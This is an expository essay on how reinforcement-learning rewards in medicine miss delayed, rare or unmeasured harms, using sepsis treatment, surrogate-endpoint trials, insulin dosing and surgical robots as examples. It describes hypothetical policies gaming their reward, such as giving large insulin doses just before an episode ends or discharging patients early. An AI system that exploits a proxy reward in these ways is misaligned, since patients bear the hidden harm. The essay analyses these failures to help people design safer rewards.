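# Delayed harms that training rewards miss: encoding long-term clinical risk in reinforcement learning

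## What does a training reward measure, and how can a harm escape it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by maximising the total numerical reward it receives along the way. Researchers have tried it in medicine because treatment is also a series of decisions, often with effects that take days or months to appear. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how the choice of what to reward can go wrong. If a system earns reward only for reaching blood-pressure targets, it may learn to give excessive doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Those doses could cause long-term harm even though the blood-pressure readings looked fine throughout.

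That illustration comes from a commentary, not an experiment, but the mechanism is simple and can be explained with a few definitions.

### One patient in intensive care

In septic shock, an infection has set off organ failure and intravenous fluids alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, so doctors add a vasopressor. The usual guideline recommends an average arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg for initial treatment (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026, *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*). Every few hours, doctors must decide how much fluid and vasopressor to give and when to change either.

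The patient's *state* is what the record holds at a given moment, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and the drugs already running. No system has access to the patient's full condition. An *action* is a treatment choice, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next few hours. After each action, the patient moves to a new state and the system receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to treatments. An *episode* is the period over which rewards count, such as one intensive-care stay. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the patient got there, the arrangement is a Markov decision process.

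Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose our patient's record covers three days in 18 four-hour steps, and the only reward is +100 for survival at the end. At the first decision, that reward is worth about 84 if $\gamma$ = 0.99 and about 17 if $\gamma$ = 0.9. The sum leaves out anything that happens after step $T$, unless the designer finds a way to include it in an earlier reward.

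### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

Most clinical rewards take one of two forms. A *terminal reward* comes once, at the end of the episode, and usually depends on whether the patient survives. An *intermediate reward* comes during the episode, for a change in some measurement. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, a 2026 paper on learning rewards from clinical notes, describes most existing systems as relying on outcomes like survival or on hand-designed physiological proxies for them.

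Terminal rewards count something that patients care about, but one number has to account for everything done over several days. If the patient dies, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the fluid on the first evening or the vasopressor on the second morning. This is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as the gap between action and outcome grows. Intermediate rewards shorten the gap but introduce the danger that Gottesman and colleagues described. For example, in *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) expect a rule that adds one point whenever mean blood pressure lies between 70 and 80 to encourage whichever actions raise the pressure directly.

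Many designers therefore mix the two. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives a recent example for sepsis. Its reward tracks the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure on which higher is worse, and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Each step earns 0.125 points for every point SOFA falls, a small penalty if SOFA stays unchanged above zero, and up to 2 points for a fall in lactate, with the signs reversed when the patient gets worse. Survival earns +15 at the end and death −15. A step in which SOFA drops from 8 to 6 and lactate drops by one unit therefore earns about 1.8 points. The formula caps the lactate term so that intermediate rewards do not outweigh the terminal one. Treatment that violates sepsis guidelines incurs a 10-point penalty. Apart from that penalty, nothing in the formula would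 register a damaged hand in a patient who survived.

Early and late results can still conflict when a reward mixes them. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a review of 46 studies, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out that short-term reward can directly contradict long-term reward, and that a treatment plan has to weigh tolerability, cost and quality of life as well as survival. The weights in a mixed reward settle these trade-offs whether or not anyone has discussed them.

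### Learning from records

A program that plays a board game can explore by trying random moves to see what follows, but trying random vasopressor doses on people in shock would be unsafe. Clinical systems therefore almost always use *offline reinforcement learning*, which means they learn a policy from records of past care without trying anything on patients. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, gives unsafe exploration as the reason and says the field therefore has many policies but little evidence from actual interventions.

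Clinical records contain only what doctors did, which can make a reward misleading. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis project by Raghu and colleagues whose reward penalised high SOFA scores and any rise in them. The resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of severe cases. Gottesman and others explained it differently. Doctors had treated the severe cases aggressively, and those patients had high SOFA scores, so the data paired aggressive treatment with low rewards. The records contained no comparable patients who had been left untreated, so the data could not show that leaving them untreated would be worse.

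Offline learning also makes it hard to tell how good a new policy is, since no patient has ever received it. *Off-policy evaluation* uses past records to estimate the return that an untried policy would have earned. One method, importance sampling, takes a weighted average of the recorded returns. For each step of a patient's stay, it takes the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient got and divides it by the probability that the doctors would choose it. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight. If doctors gave a certain dose to a fifth of such patients and the new policy would give it to four fifths, that step multiplies the weight by four. Patients whose care resembled the new policy get most of the weight, so the estimate may depend on very few people (a few dozen out of 3,855, in one sepsis example from Gottesman and colleagues). *Batch Policy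 Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proposed fitted Q-evaluation, which uses no weights. It trains a regression model to predict the return from a state and an action. The training target for each recorded step is the reward received plus γ times the model's current prediction for the next state, assuming that the new policy chooses the treatment there. With repeated refitting, the predictions for earlier decisions come to include later rewards. The estimate tends to be steadier but can be biased, especially where there are few records. Both methods estimate the return as the designer defined it, so they also miss any harm that the reward leaves out.

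### The AI Clinician

A system from 2018 has all of these parts, and much later work on sepsis builds on its design. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's data, taken around the estimated onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the patients' measurements into 750 states. The 25 actions combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor, the lowest level of each being none. The researchers then counted how often patients moved from one state to another under each action, discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and solved for the policy with the highest expected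 return. They discarded the rare transitions as a safety measure, to keep the policy to treatments that doctors had given fairly often.

The only reward came at the end of each patient's record, and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each record covered at most three days and the 90-day result counted as its last step, so the weeks in between added no further discount. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had deliberately picked 90-day survival instead of targeting blood pressure because survival is what matters to patients. They cited trials in which better short-term readings had gone with worse survival. They added that senior doctors often have to remind trainees that "making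 the numbers look good" can be the wrong way to treat someone.

They tested the policy on a second database of 79,073 admissions from 128 US hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available there. Weighted importance sampling, a variant that rescales the weights to reduce their variation, gave the AI policy a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses happened to match the recommended ones. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. According to the 2019 reply, the doses would mostly have been low.

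The estimated value of 84.5 is close to the return if *every* patient survived, which is about 84 on a rough calculation that assumes every record ran for 18 steps. On the same arithmetic, the second database's hospital mortality of 16.4% gives a return of about 57, which is what the method found for the doctors. The estimate should not be read as a forecast of lives saved, and the 2019 reply did not offer it as one. It called the work a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct treatment. In 2026, Xu and colleagues still divided fluids and vasopressors into 25 actions and used ±100 for survival or death as one of their standard comparisons.

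### Delayed, rare and unmeasured

The AI Clinician was not rewarded for raising blood pressure, so it avoided the mistake in the opening example. But it received the same reward, +100, whether a surviving patient left hospital unhurt or without their fingers.

Vasopressors can do that kind of damage by narrowing the vessels and depriving the hands and feet of blood. Higher peak doses and longer treatment raise the risk. *Vasopressor‐Associated Limb Ischemia Resulting in Quadruple Amputation in Suspected Septic Shock*, a case report, puts the incidence of this injury at about 0.25% of patients who receive the drugs, and up to 70% of injured patients who survive need an amputation. A reward might miss this injury for three separate reasons.

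A *delayed harm* is one that an action causes but that becomes visible only later, often after the episode has ended. *Symmetrical peripheral gangrene caused by urosepsis* collects earlier cases in which gangrene typically appeared one to four days after blood pressure fell or vasopressors began. Shock and abnormal clotting contribute to the gangrene along with the drugs. The amputations came much later. One patient had an amputation at three weeks, and another lost a leg below the knee on day 65 and part of the other foot on day 86. A 72-hour record would contain none of these operations.

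The injury is also rare. About 6,000 of the MIMIC-III patients received vasopressors during the recorded period, so at a rate of 0.25% one would expect about 15 cases, spread over 750 states and 25 actions, which is very little to learn from. Rarity also shrinks the average penalty. If the designer subtracted a full 100 points for each such injury, the average penalty per treated patient would be a quarter of a point, equivalent to a rise in mortality of about an eighth of a percentage point. That may be the right weight, but a policy could earn an excellent average reward and still injure more people this way.

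The harm is also unmeasured, in the sense that no part of the reward depends on it. The amputations on days 65 and 86 would have gone uncounted even though both fell within the AI Clinician's 90-day horizon, because the only outcome recorded at day 90 was whether the patient was alive. How rare the harm appears depends partly on who looks for it and how they define it. *Clinical Efficiency of Vasopressin or Its Analogs in Comparison With Catecholamines Alone*, a meta-analysis, pooled nine studies of septic shock that reported loss of blood flow to the fingers or toes and found 105 cases among 2,929 patients, or 3.6%. That figure is not directly comparable with the lower rate above, because these patients were sicker than the average vasopressor patient and the definition was different. Still, a designer using the lower rate would expect about 15 cases in MIMIC-III, while one using 3.6% would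 expect more than 200.

A harm can have any one of the three properties without the other two. A violent allergic reaction is rare, but it is immediate and hard to overlook. Discomfort on a ventilator is common and immediate, and may never be recorded as a number. Slow loss of kidney function after a hospital stay is delayed, though a routine blood test will find it if someone orders one. Each property needs a different remedy. Following patients for longer would capture the day-86 amputation, but the designer would still have the same 15 cases. Pooling records from a hundred more hospitals would supply plenty of cases, but they would be useless if none of the hospitals had recorded who lost a foot.

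## Have early signs of success misled doctors before?

Doctors have long treated patients to improve *surrogate endpoints*, early measurements that researchers or doctors use in place of the outcome that matters to the patient, such as blood sugar in place of survival. In four well-known randomised trials, the treatment with the better early measurements also had the higher death rate. All four measurements would be plausible intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning.

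### Heart rhythm and blood oxygen

After a heart attack, people with many premature ventricular beats (extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers) are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Every patient first tried the drugs, and those whose extra beats subsided on a portable heart recorder were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. By March 1989, 2,309 people had joined and 1,727 had been randomly assigned, so every patient in the comparison had already shown an early sign of success.

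The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. By then, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common on the drugs. The investigators stopped that part of the trial but could not explain why the drugs had killed people.

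A reward that subtracts a point for every premature beat would repeat this mistake. If the reward consists only of penalties, an early death can also produce a higher return than a long life with an irregular heartbeat, because a patient who dies has no more premature beats.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a critique of trial statistics, describes a similar case in a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide. At week six, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients who still had recordings showed severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But by then 9 of the 48 people who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic and added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

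Doctors can go wrong even when they maximise something vital, such as oxygen in the blood, rather than suppress a sign of risk, such as premature beats. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflamed lungs fill with fluid and the patient usually needs a ventilator. Doctors used to set it to deliver 10 to 15 ml of air per kilogram of body weight with each breath, compared with the 6 to 7 ml per kilogram that a healthy person breathes at rest. They were aiming for adequate oxygen and a normal carbon dioxide level.

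The ARDS Network, a group of US hospitals, compared ventilator breaths of 12 ml and 6 ml per kilogram of predicted body weight. For the first couple of days, patients on the larger breaths had better oxygenation, measured as the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood relative to the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathed, but they were more likely to die. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reports mortality of 39.8% with large breaths and 31.0% with small ones. The difference was big enough that the investigators stopped the trial at 861 patients instead of the planned 1,000. Wiedemann and Arroliga note in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome* that three of the earlier trials found no survival benefit from smaller breaths, but each had at most 120 patients and reduced the breaths by less.

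Wiedemann and Arroliga, investigators in the ARDS Network trial, also explain how the injury probably happens. ARDS damages the lungs unevenly, so a large breath overstretches the small part that still works. The stretched tissue releases inflammatory molecules, which can reach the bloodstream and injure other organs. Only about 16% of ARDS deaths come from respiratory failure. In the trial, kidney function was the same in both groups for the first four days and differed after that. A three-day record, like those used to develop the AI Clinician, would have ended too early to show this difference.

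A reward function that gives a bonus for each rise in the oxygen ratio would repeat this mistake. Adding a penalty for collapsed lungs, the obvious ventilator injury, would not have helped, because they were equally common in the two groups. The oxygen bonus could also favour inhaled nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels in the lungs. *Inhaled nitric oxide for acute respiratory distress syndrome in adults*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, found that the gas raised the oxygen ratio by an average of 15 mmHg across eight studies. In the three studies that reported on dialysis and similar kidney support, 31% of patients given the gas needed such support, compared with 20% of those not given it.

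### Blood sugar over days and over years

Critically ill people often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. Doctors had better grounds for treatment in this case, because a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients at one hospital found that using insulin to keep glucose near normal reduced deaths. A second trial there, in 1,200 medical patients, found fewer complications but no fewer deaths. According to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, many professional bodies then recommended tight glucose control, based mostly on these two studies.

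NICE-SUGAR, a trial of 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals, then compared a glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dl with a looser one of 180 or less. A computer algorithm guided the insulin in both groups and worked as intended, with average glucose at 115 mg/dl under tight control and 144 under the looser target. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) report in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* that 27.5% of the tight-control group had died by day 90, against 24.9% of the other group, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points, so the effect could be quite small.

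The timing of the deaths matters when choosing where an episode ends. The median stay in intensive care was six days. At day 28, the tight-control group had 43 more deaths, a difference that could easily have been chance (P = 0.17). By day 90, it had 78 more.

Suppose a designer gives one point for every four-hour step in which glucose is within the tight range, plus 100 points for survival to day 90 and minus 100 for death. This looks like a sensible mixture of early and late rewards. The extra deaths would cost the tight policy 5.2 points per patient on average (2.6% of the 200-point gap between living and dying). But the median patient spent 4.2 days on the study treatment, or about 25 steps. If tight control brought just six more of those 25 readings into range, the designer's reward would favour the policy that killed more people. (This ignores discounting, which would usually make things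 worse by shrinking the late penalty.)

The obvious repair is to add a penalty for low blood sugar to the reward. Severe hypoglycaemia, a glucose of 40 mg/dl or less, occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group. *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* cites a later analysis in which 35.4% of NICE-SUGAR patients with severe hypoglycaemia died, compared with 23.5% of those who never had low blood sugar. However, sicker patients are more prone to hypoglycaemia, so a designer cannot use that gap to decide how large the penalty should be. Finfer and colleagues did not identify the cause of the excess deaths in the tight-control group.

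The ACCORD trial tested a similar question in type 2 diabetes, over years instead of days. Its early measurement was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The investigators randomised 10,251 people at high risk of heart disease either to intensive drug treatment aiming for an HbA1c below 6.0% or to a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9%. The intensive group got down to 6.4% and the standard group to 7.5%. According to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*, 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or roughly 5% and 4%. The investigators ended intensive treatment after about three and a half years, two years early.

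A second diabetes trial, ADVANCE, makes the result harder to interpret. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares the two trials and reports that ADVANCE's intensive group also finished at an HbA1c of 6.4%, but deaths were 7% lower than under standard treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. A reward for reaching 6.4% would score both regimens equally. A reward for each point of improvement would be worse, because it would give the ACCORD regimen about twice as much credit. ACCORD's patients started at a median of 8.1%, compared with 7.2% in ADVANCE.

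Researchers still disagree about why more people died in ACCORD. Hypoglycaemia is one possible cause. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 review, notes that later analyses also linked death to patients' characteristics at the outset, including an HbA1c above 8.5% and nerve damage. A 2023 reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, even reports a benefit after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. That adjustment depends on modelling assumptions that the original randomised comparison does not need, so the original result deserves more weight.

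### What a surrogate would have to satisfy

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. Write $Z$ for the treatment (1 if the patient gets it, 0 if not), $S$ for the early measurement and $Y$ for the outcome that matters. Prentice required that a treatment with no effect on $S$ should have no effect on $Y$, and the other way round:

$$P(S \mid Z) = P(S) \iff P(Y \mid Z) = P(Y)$$

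To check this in practice, researchers mostly rely on a further condition, usually known as the *Prentice criterion*:

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Once you know a patient's early measurement $S$, knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict their outcome any better, because $S$ captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The measurement must also predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect both.

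The criterion is much stronger than a correlation between $S$ and $Y$. Take a measurement that is either good ($S=1$) or poor ($S=0$), and let $Y=1$ mean survival. If the criterion holds in a randomised trial, the effect of treatment on survival is a product of two differences:

$$\big[P(S{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(S{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\big] \times \big[P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}0)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the treatment improves the reading, and the second is how much better people with good readings do. If both are positive, the treatment must save lives. Without the criterion, both can be positive while the treatment kills people. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group:

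| Early reading | Untreated patients | Untreated survivors | Treated patients | Treated survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 400 | 360 (90%) | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| Poor | 600 | 420 (70%) | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 1,000 | 750 (75%) |

Treatment doubles the number of good readings, and people with good readings are more likely to survive in both the treated and untreated groups. But treatment lowers survival by 3 percentage points, because it does some damage that the reading does not detect. Someone who knew only the untreated survival rates and the improvement in readings would multiply 0.4 by 0.2 and predict a rise of 8 points. A system rewarded only for good readings would always choose treatment.

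CAST came close to this in real life. Among the people who tried the drugs in CAST and its successor trial, those whose extra beats were easy to suppress later had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose beats were hard to suppress. The most likely explanation is that a heart that responds easily is a healthier heart, which would make suppression a sign of good health rather than a cause of it. A program learning from ordinary records would find the same correlation, with no randomised placebo group to check it against.

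### The case for early measurements

Early measurements are still useful to doctors, and some surrogates work very well. HIV drugs that keep the virus undetectable in the blood also prevent AIDS and early death, and regulators approve new ones on that measurement without waiting to count deaths. CAST and ACCORD are famous because the surrogate failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often surrogates fail in general.

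Waiting for proof can also cause harm. NICE-SUGAR took almost four years to enrol and follow its patients, even though it measured deaths within 90 days, which is not a long delay by medical standards. Suppose a treatment lowered mortality by 8.8 percentage points, as small breaths did in ARDS, and 10,000 people a year could have it. Each year of waiting would then lead to about 880 avoidable deaths. An early measurement that correctly identified such a treatment a year sooner would be very useful, even if it were sometimes wrong about other treatments.

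ARDS also had a better early measurement than oxygen. Wiedemann and Arroliga report that blood levels of interleukin-6, an inflammatory molecule, fell further in the small-breath group within the first few days. Picking the right marker is easier after a trial than before it, but interleukin-6 was at least closer to the suspected mechanism of injury. HbA1c is useful too. According to *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality*, intensive treatment reduced small-vessel disease in ACCORD and ADVANCE, even though neither trial found a significant effect on its main cardiovascular outcome. Diabetes harms the eyes and kidneys by damaging small vessels, so a patient whose main worry is blindness might reasonably care about HbA1c.

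Doctors can also apply the lesson of a failed surrogate too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 paper, argues that doctors extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that flecainide would harm them.

I think this reply succeeds for surrogates that researchers have checked against the late outcome, for the kind of treatment in question.

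HIV drugs meet that condition because many trials have measured both the virus and the deaths. A reinforcement-learning system is a harder case, since its purpose is to find doses and combinations that doctors have not systematically tried. Patients in ACCORD and ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c in different ways, and only ACCORD had a clear excess of deaths. A reading that predicted survival under the old treatments may not predict it under a policy trained to improve that reading. The same doubt applies to rewards built on organ-failure scores and to the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements to forecast the late outcome.

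## By what routes does a later harm drop out of the objective?

A later harm can be lost at several points besides the choice of what to measure. The designer may end the episode before the harm occurs, or discount so steeply that it counts for almost nothing. The records or simulator may not include the harm, or may contain too few cases to learn from. Averaging over patients can hide it. Sometimes the harm is in both the data and the reward, but the algorithm attributes it to the wrong treatment.

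### The episode ends before the harm

Suppose a designer trains an insulin pump's software in 24-hour episodes that run from midnight to midnight, with a reward for every glucose reading in the healthy range. At 11 pm a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dl, which is too high. A large dose of insulin brings it down to 170 by midnight, when the episode ends. The insulin keeps working for several hours, and by 2 am the patient's glucose is 45, which is dangerously low. The same dose at 11 am would have caused several bad readings that afternoon and lowered that episode's reward. If the recorded state includes the time of day, training will favour safer doses in the morning and dangerously large ones just before midnight.

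A window of this length is realistic. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) used 24-hour replays to check changes to insulin-dosing software.

The usual fix is to add an estimate of the future return from the patient's final state when the episode is cut off. This estimate would probably account for the 2 am low, because the training episodes include patients with falling glucose and plenty of active insulin at other hours. It would not account for eye damage after ten years of high glucose, because none of the episodes includes such damage.

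Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, note that researchers may adjust the horizon in the lab until the system behaves as they want. They argue that in the real world, the horizon also determines which burdens the system shifts onto others. Their example is a driverless car, but hospitals have the same problem. If an episode ends when the patient leaves intensive care, and each day there subtracts a point from the reward, the policy earns a higher reward by sending patients to the ward early. A patient who comes back two days later starts a new episode, so the return doesn't count against the early discharge.

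### Discounting shrinks the harm

Even if the designer extends the episode to 90 days, discounting can nearly remove a late harm from the objective. Discounting multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, and 90 days contain 540 four-hour steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 100 points on day 90 counts as $100 \times 0.99^{540}$, or about 0.4 points, in a decision on day 0.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor does:

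| Length of one step | Steps in 90 days | Weight left with γ = 0.99 | γ needed to keep half the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 90 | 40% | 0.9923 |
| 4 hours | 540 | 0.4% | 0.9987 |
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 4 in 10 billion | 0.9997 |

If a designer shortens the steps from four hours to one to respond faster to changes in blood pressure, but leaves γ unchanged, the 90-day harm is discounted four times as often and in effect drops out of the objective. Health economists also discount future health, but commonly at around 3% a year, so a harm 90 days away keeps more than 99% of its weight.

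Discounting can change which treatment looks best. Take a treatment that gains 1 point now and carries a 20% chance of a loss of 10 points after $k$ steps. The expected loss is 2 points, so without discounting the treatment is worth −1 and the policy should avoid it. With discounting its value is

$$1 - 0.2 \times 10 \times \gamma^k = 1 - 2\gamma^k$$

This is positive whenever $\gamma^k$ is below one half. For γ = 0.95, that happens once $k$ exceeds $\ln 2 / (-\ln 0.95)$, or about 13.5 steps. The patient's prospects are equally bad whenever the loss comes, but the treatment is worth −0.55 if the loss comes after 5 steps, −0.03 after 13, +0.02 after 14, and +0.57 after 30.

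With four-hour steps, the crossover at 13.5 steps comes after 54 hours. Raising γ to 0.99 moves it to about 69 steps, or eleven and a half days. One of the gangrene patients described earlier had an amputation after three weeks, so even the higher discount factor would have cut the weight of that loss in the objective by more than half.

Using a discount factor closer to 1 is a better way to keep a later harm in the objective than enlarging its penalty. With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, the penalty would have to be about 227 times larger to cancel the discount at 90 days. An identical injury on day 10 would then count at about 124 times its intended weight, and the policy might refuse useful treatment to avoid it. However, a discount factor closer to 1 makes estimates less stable, because each decision's value then depends on many more later events.

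The AI Clinician avoided most of the shrinkage in another way, by placing 90-day survival at the last step of a record that covers at most three days. Later ward care, second infections and rehabilitation also affect whether a patient is alive at day 90, but none of them has its own step in the record, so training attributes the whole outcome to at most 18 early decisions.

If later care is unrelated to the early treatment, it only adds noise, which averages out with more patients. If the two are related, later care biases the estimated effect of the treatment. Suppose the hospitals that give more vasopressor also have better rehabilitation. The algorithm would attribute to the vasopressor lives that the rehabilitation saved, and more patients from the same hospitals would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

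### Nothing measures the harm

Designers of surgical robots, for example, can measure movement precisely but know much less about what happens to the patient. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on robots that learn tasks such as suturing, cutting and holding tissue out of the way. Most of these systems optimise the length of the instrument's path, the time taken, the smoothness of the movement or the force applied. The review reports that these measures do not reliably correlate with blood loss, length of hospital stay, recovery time or the rate of anastomotic leaks.

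An anastomosis is a join between two cut ends of an organ such as the bowel. If the join leaks, the bowel's contents escape into the abdomen, usually some days after the operation. A robot could sew the join quickly, along a short path, and receive its full reward at the last stitch. Any leak would occur long after the episode ended. In a simulator, extending the episode by a week would not reveal the leak, because the simulated patient has no healing tissue or bacteria.

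The simulators also limit what a designer can penalise. According to Shahid and colleagues, the fast ones that run on graphics processors can reproduce how soft tissue moves when an instrument pulls it, but not bleeding or how blood supply affects the tissue. If a designer subtracts 50 points for a haemorrhage, that penalty will never apply in these simulators.

Some tissue damage is easier to detect. The review describes needle-passing policies that satisfy a distance reward with violent jerks, which a force sensor would register. It also gives figures for how much each type of failure lowers the success rate, but these come from simulations, not clinical measurements.

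The review found no reports of a reinforcement-learning system operating autonomously on a living person, so there are no patient outcomes yet to put into the reward. The reviewers roughly estimate that 65–70% of the work was done only in simulation. Their totals also need care, because they give 220 as both the number of included studies and the number of references, and the references include guidelines and background reading.

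The insulin simulator in *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* models how glucose and insulin interact but leaves out influences such as hydration and illness. People with type 1 diabetes often need more insulin during an infection, and too little can lead to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A policy trained only on simulated patients who never fall ill has no examples from which to learn this. The paper's replay method also assumes that insulin acts linearly, so it cannot reliably predict the body's responses to severe hypoglycaemia, such as releasing its own glucose.

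Designers cannot model everything, and omissions are often harmless, but Lambert and colleagues worry about those that shift a risk onto someone else. A driverless car whose sensors detect only the road surface leaves pedestrians to keep themselves safe. Similarly, a robot that ignores bleeding leaves the surgeon standing by to deal with it.

### The data hold too few cases

A harm can also drop out of the objective when the records measure it but hardly anyone in them suffered it. *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* (Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that trained a system to plan radiotherapy for pancreatic cancer on the treatment plans of 16 patients and tested it on 24 more. The system's plans were about as good as the clinical ones. If this kind of radiation gave one patient in 50 a bleeding ulcer some months later, the chance that a group of 16 contained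 no such patient would be $0.98^{16}$, or 72%. Even if doctors had followed all 16 for years and found no ulcers, the true rate could still be as high as 17% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit).

Small samples are common in this field. Eckardt and colleagues recommend pooling data from several hospitals, though they warn that this adds variation between centres. They also discuss adding synthetic patients from a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce artificial records resembling the real ones. A lung-cancer project did this to enlarge a dataset of 114 patients. Synthetic patients may help an algorithm learn common patterns, but I don't see how they could help with a complication that none of the real patients had, because the network would have no examples of it to learn from.

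Another problem is that surgical recordings mostly show surgery going well. Shahid and colleagues list the scarcity of failures in demonstration data as a persistent weakness. A robot that learns from skilled surgeons sees many intact blood vessels and very few torn ones, so it gets little evidence about what follows a tear. Recording more operations by the same surgeons would add such cases only slowly.

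### An average over patients hides the harm

With enough data, a system may estimate a treatment's average effect very accurately and still injure the same minority of patients every time. This can happen when patients differ in ways the recorded state does not include. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a diabetes simulator in which patients vary in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb and clear it, and the learning system observes none of these parameters.

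Here is an invented case. A strong dose of insulin gains 2 points for nine patients in ten, whose glucose settles in the healthy range. The tenth patient is unusually sensitive and loses 10 points to severe hypoglycaemia. A weak dose gains nothing for anyone. If all ten have the same recorded state, the policy has to treat them alike, and the strong dose has an average value of

$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0.8$$

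The policy therefore gives everyone the strong dose. More data of the same kind would only confirm the 0.8. If the state included insulin sensitivity, the policy could give the sensitive patients the weak dose and raise the average to 1.8.

For insulin, this problem can be partly solved because a patient's sensitivity affects glucose within hours. A policy given the last few doses, and how far glucose fell after each, can estimate roughly how sensitive the patient is. Susceptibility to a late injury is harder to infer, because two patients may respond identically to a drug for a month before only one of them loses kidney function.

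### The wrong treatment gets the blame

The remaining route is the hardest to notice, because the harm is recorded and fully included in the reward. Eckardt and colleagues point out that in cancer care it is difficult to link one dose change to a result such as how long the patient lives without a relapse. By the time the cancer returns, the patient may have had several more dose changes, a course of radiotherapy and a different drug.

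There is another difficulty besides the time gap. The toy treatment again has an immediate gain of 1 and a 20% chance of a later loss of 10, but this time there is no discounting. Half the patients in the records received it, and the other half received a safe alternative that gains nothing. The treatment raises blood pressure at once. In a fifth of the patients who get it, it also starts an injury that doctors notice only at the end of the stay. Until then, all the patients have the same recorded state.

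Many algorithms, including the one behind the AI Clinician, value a treatment as the reward that follows it plus the estimated value of the next state. Here the next state looks the same for everyone, and its estimated value is −1, because a tenth of all the patients will go on to lose 10 points. The results are:

| | Reward now | Estimated value of next state | Estimated total | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
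| Treatment | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Safe alternative | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

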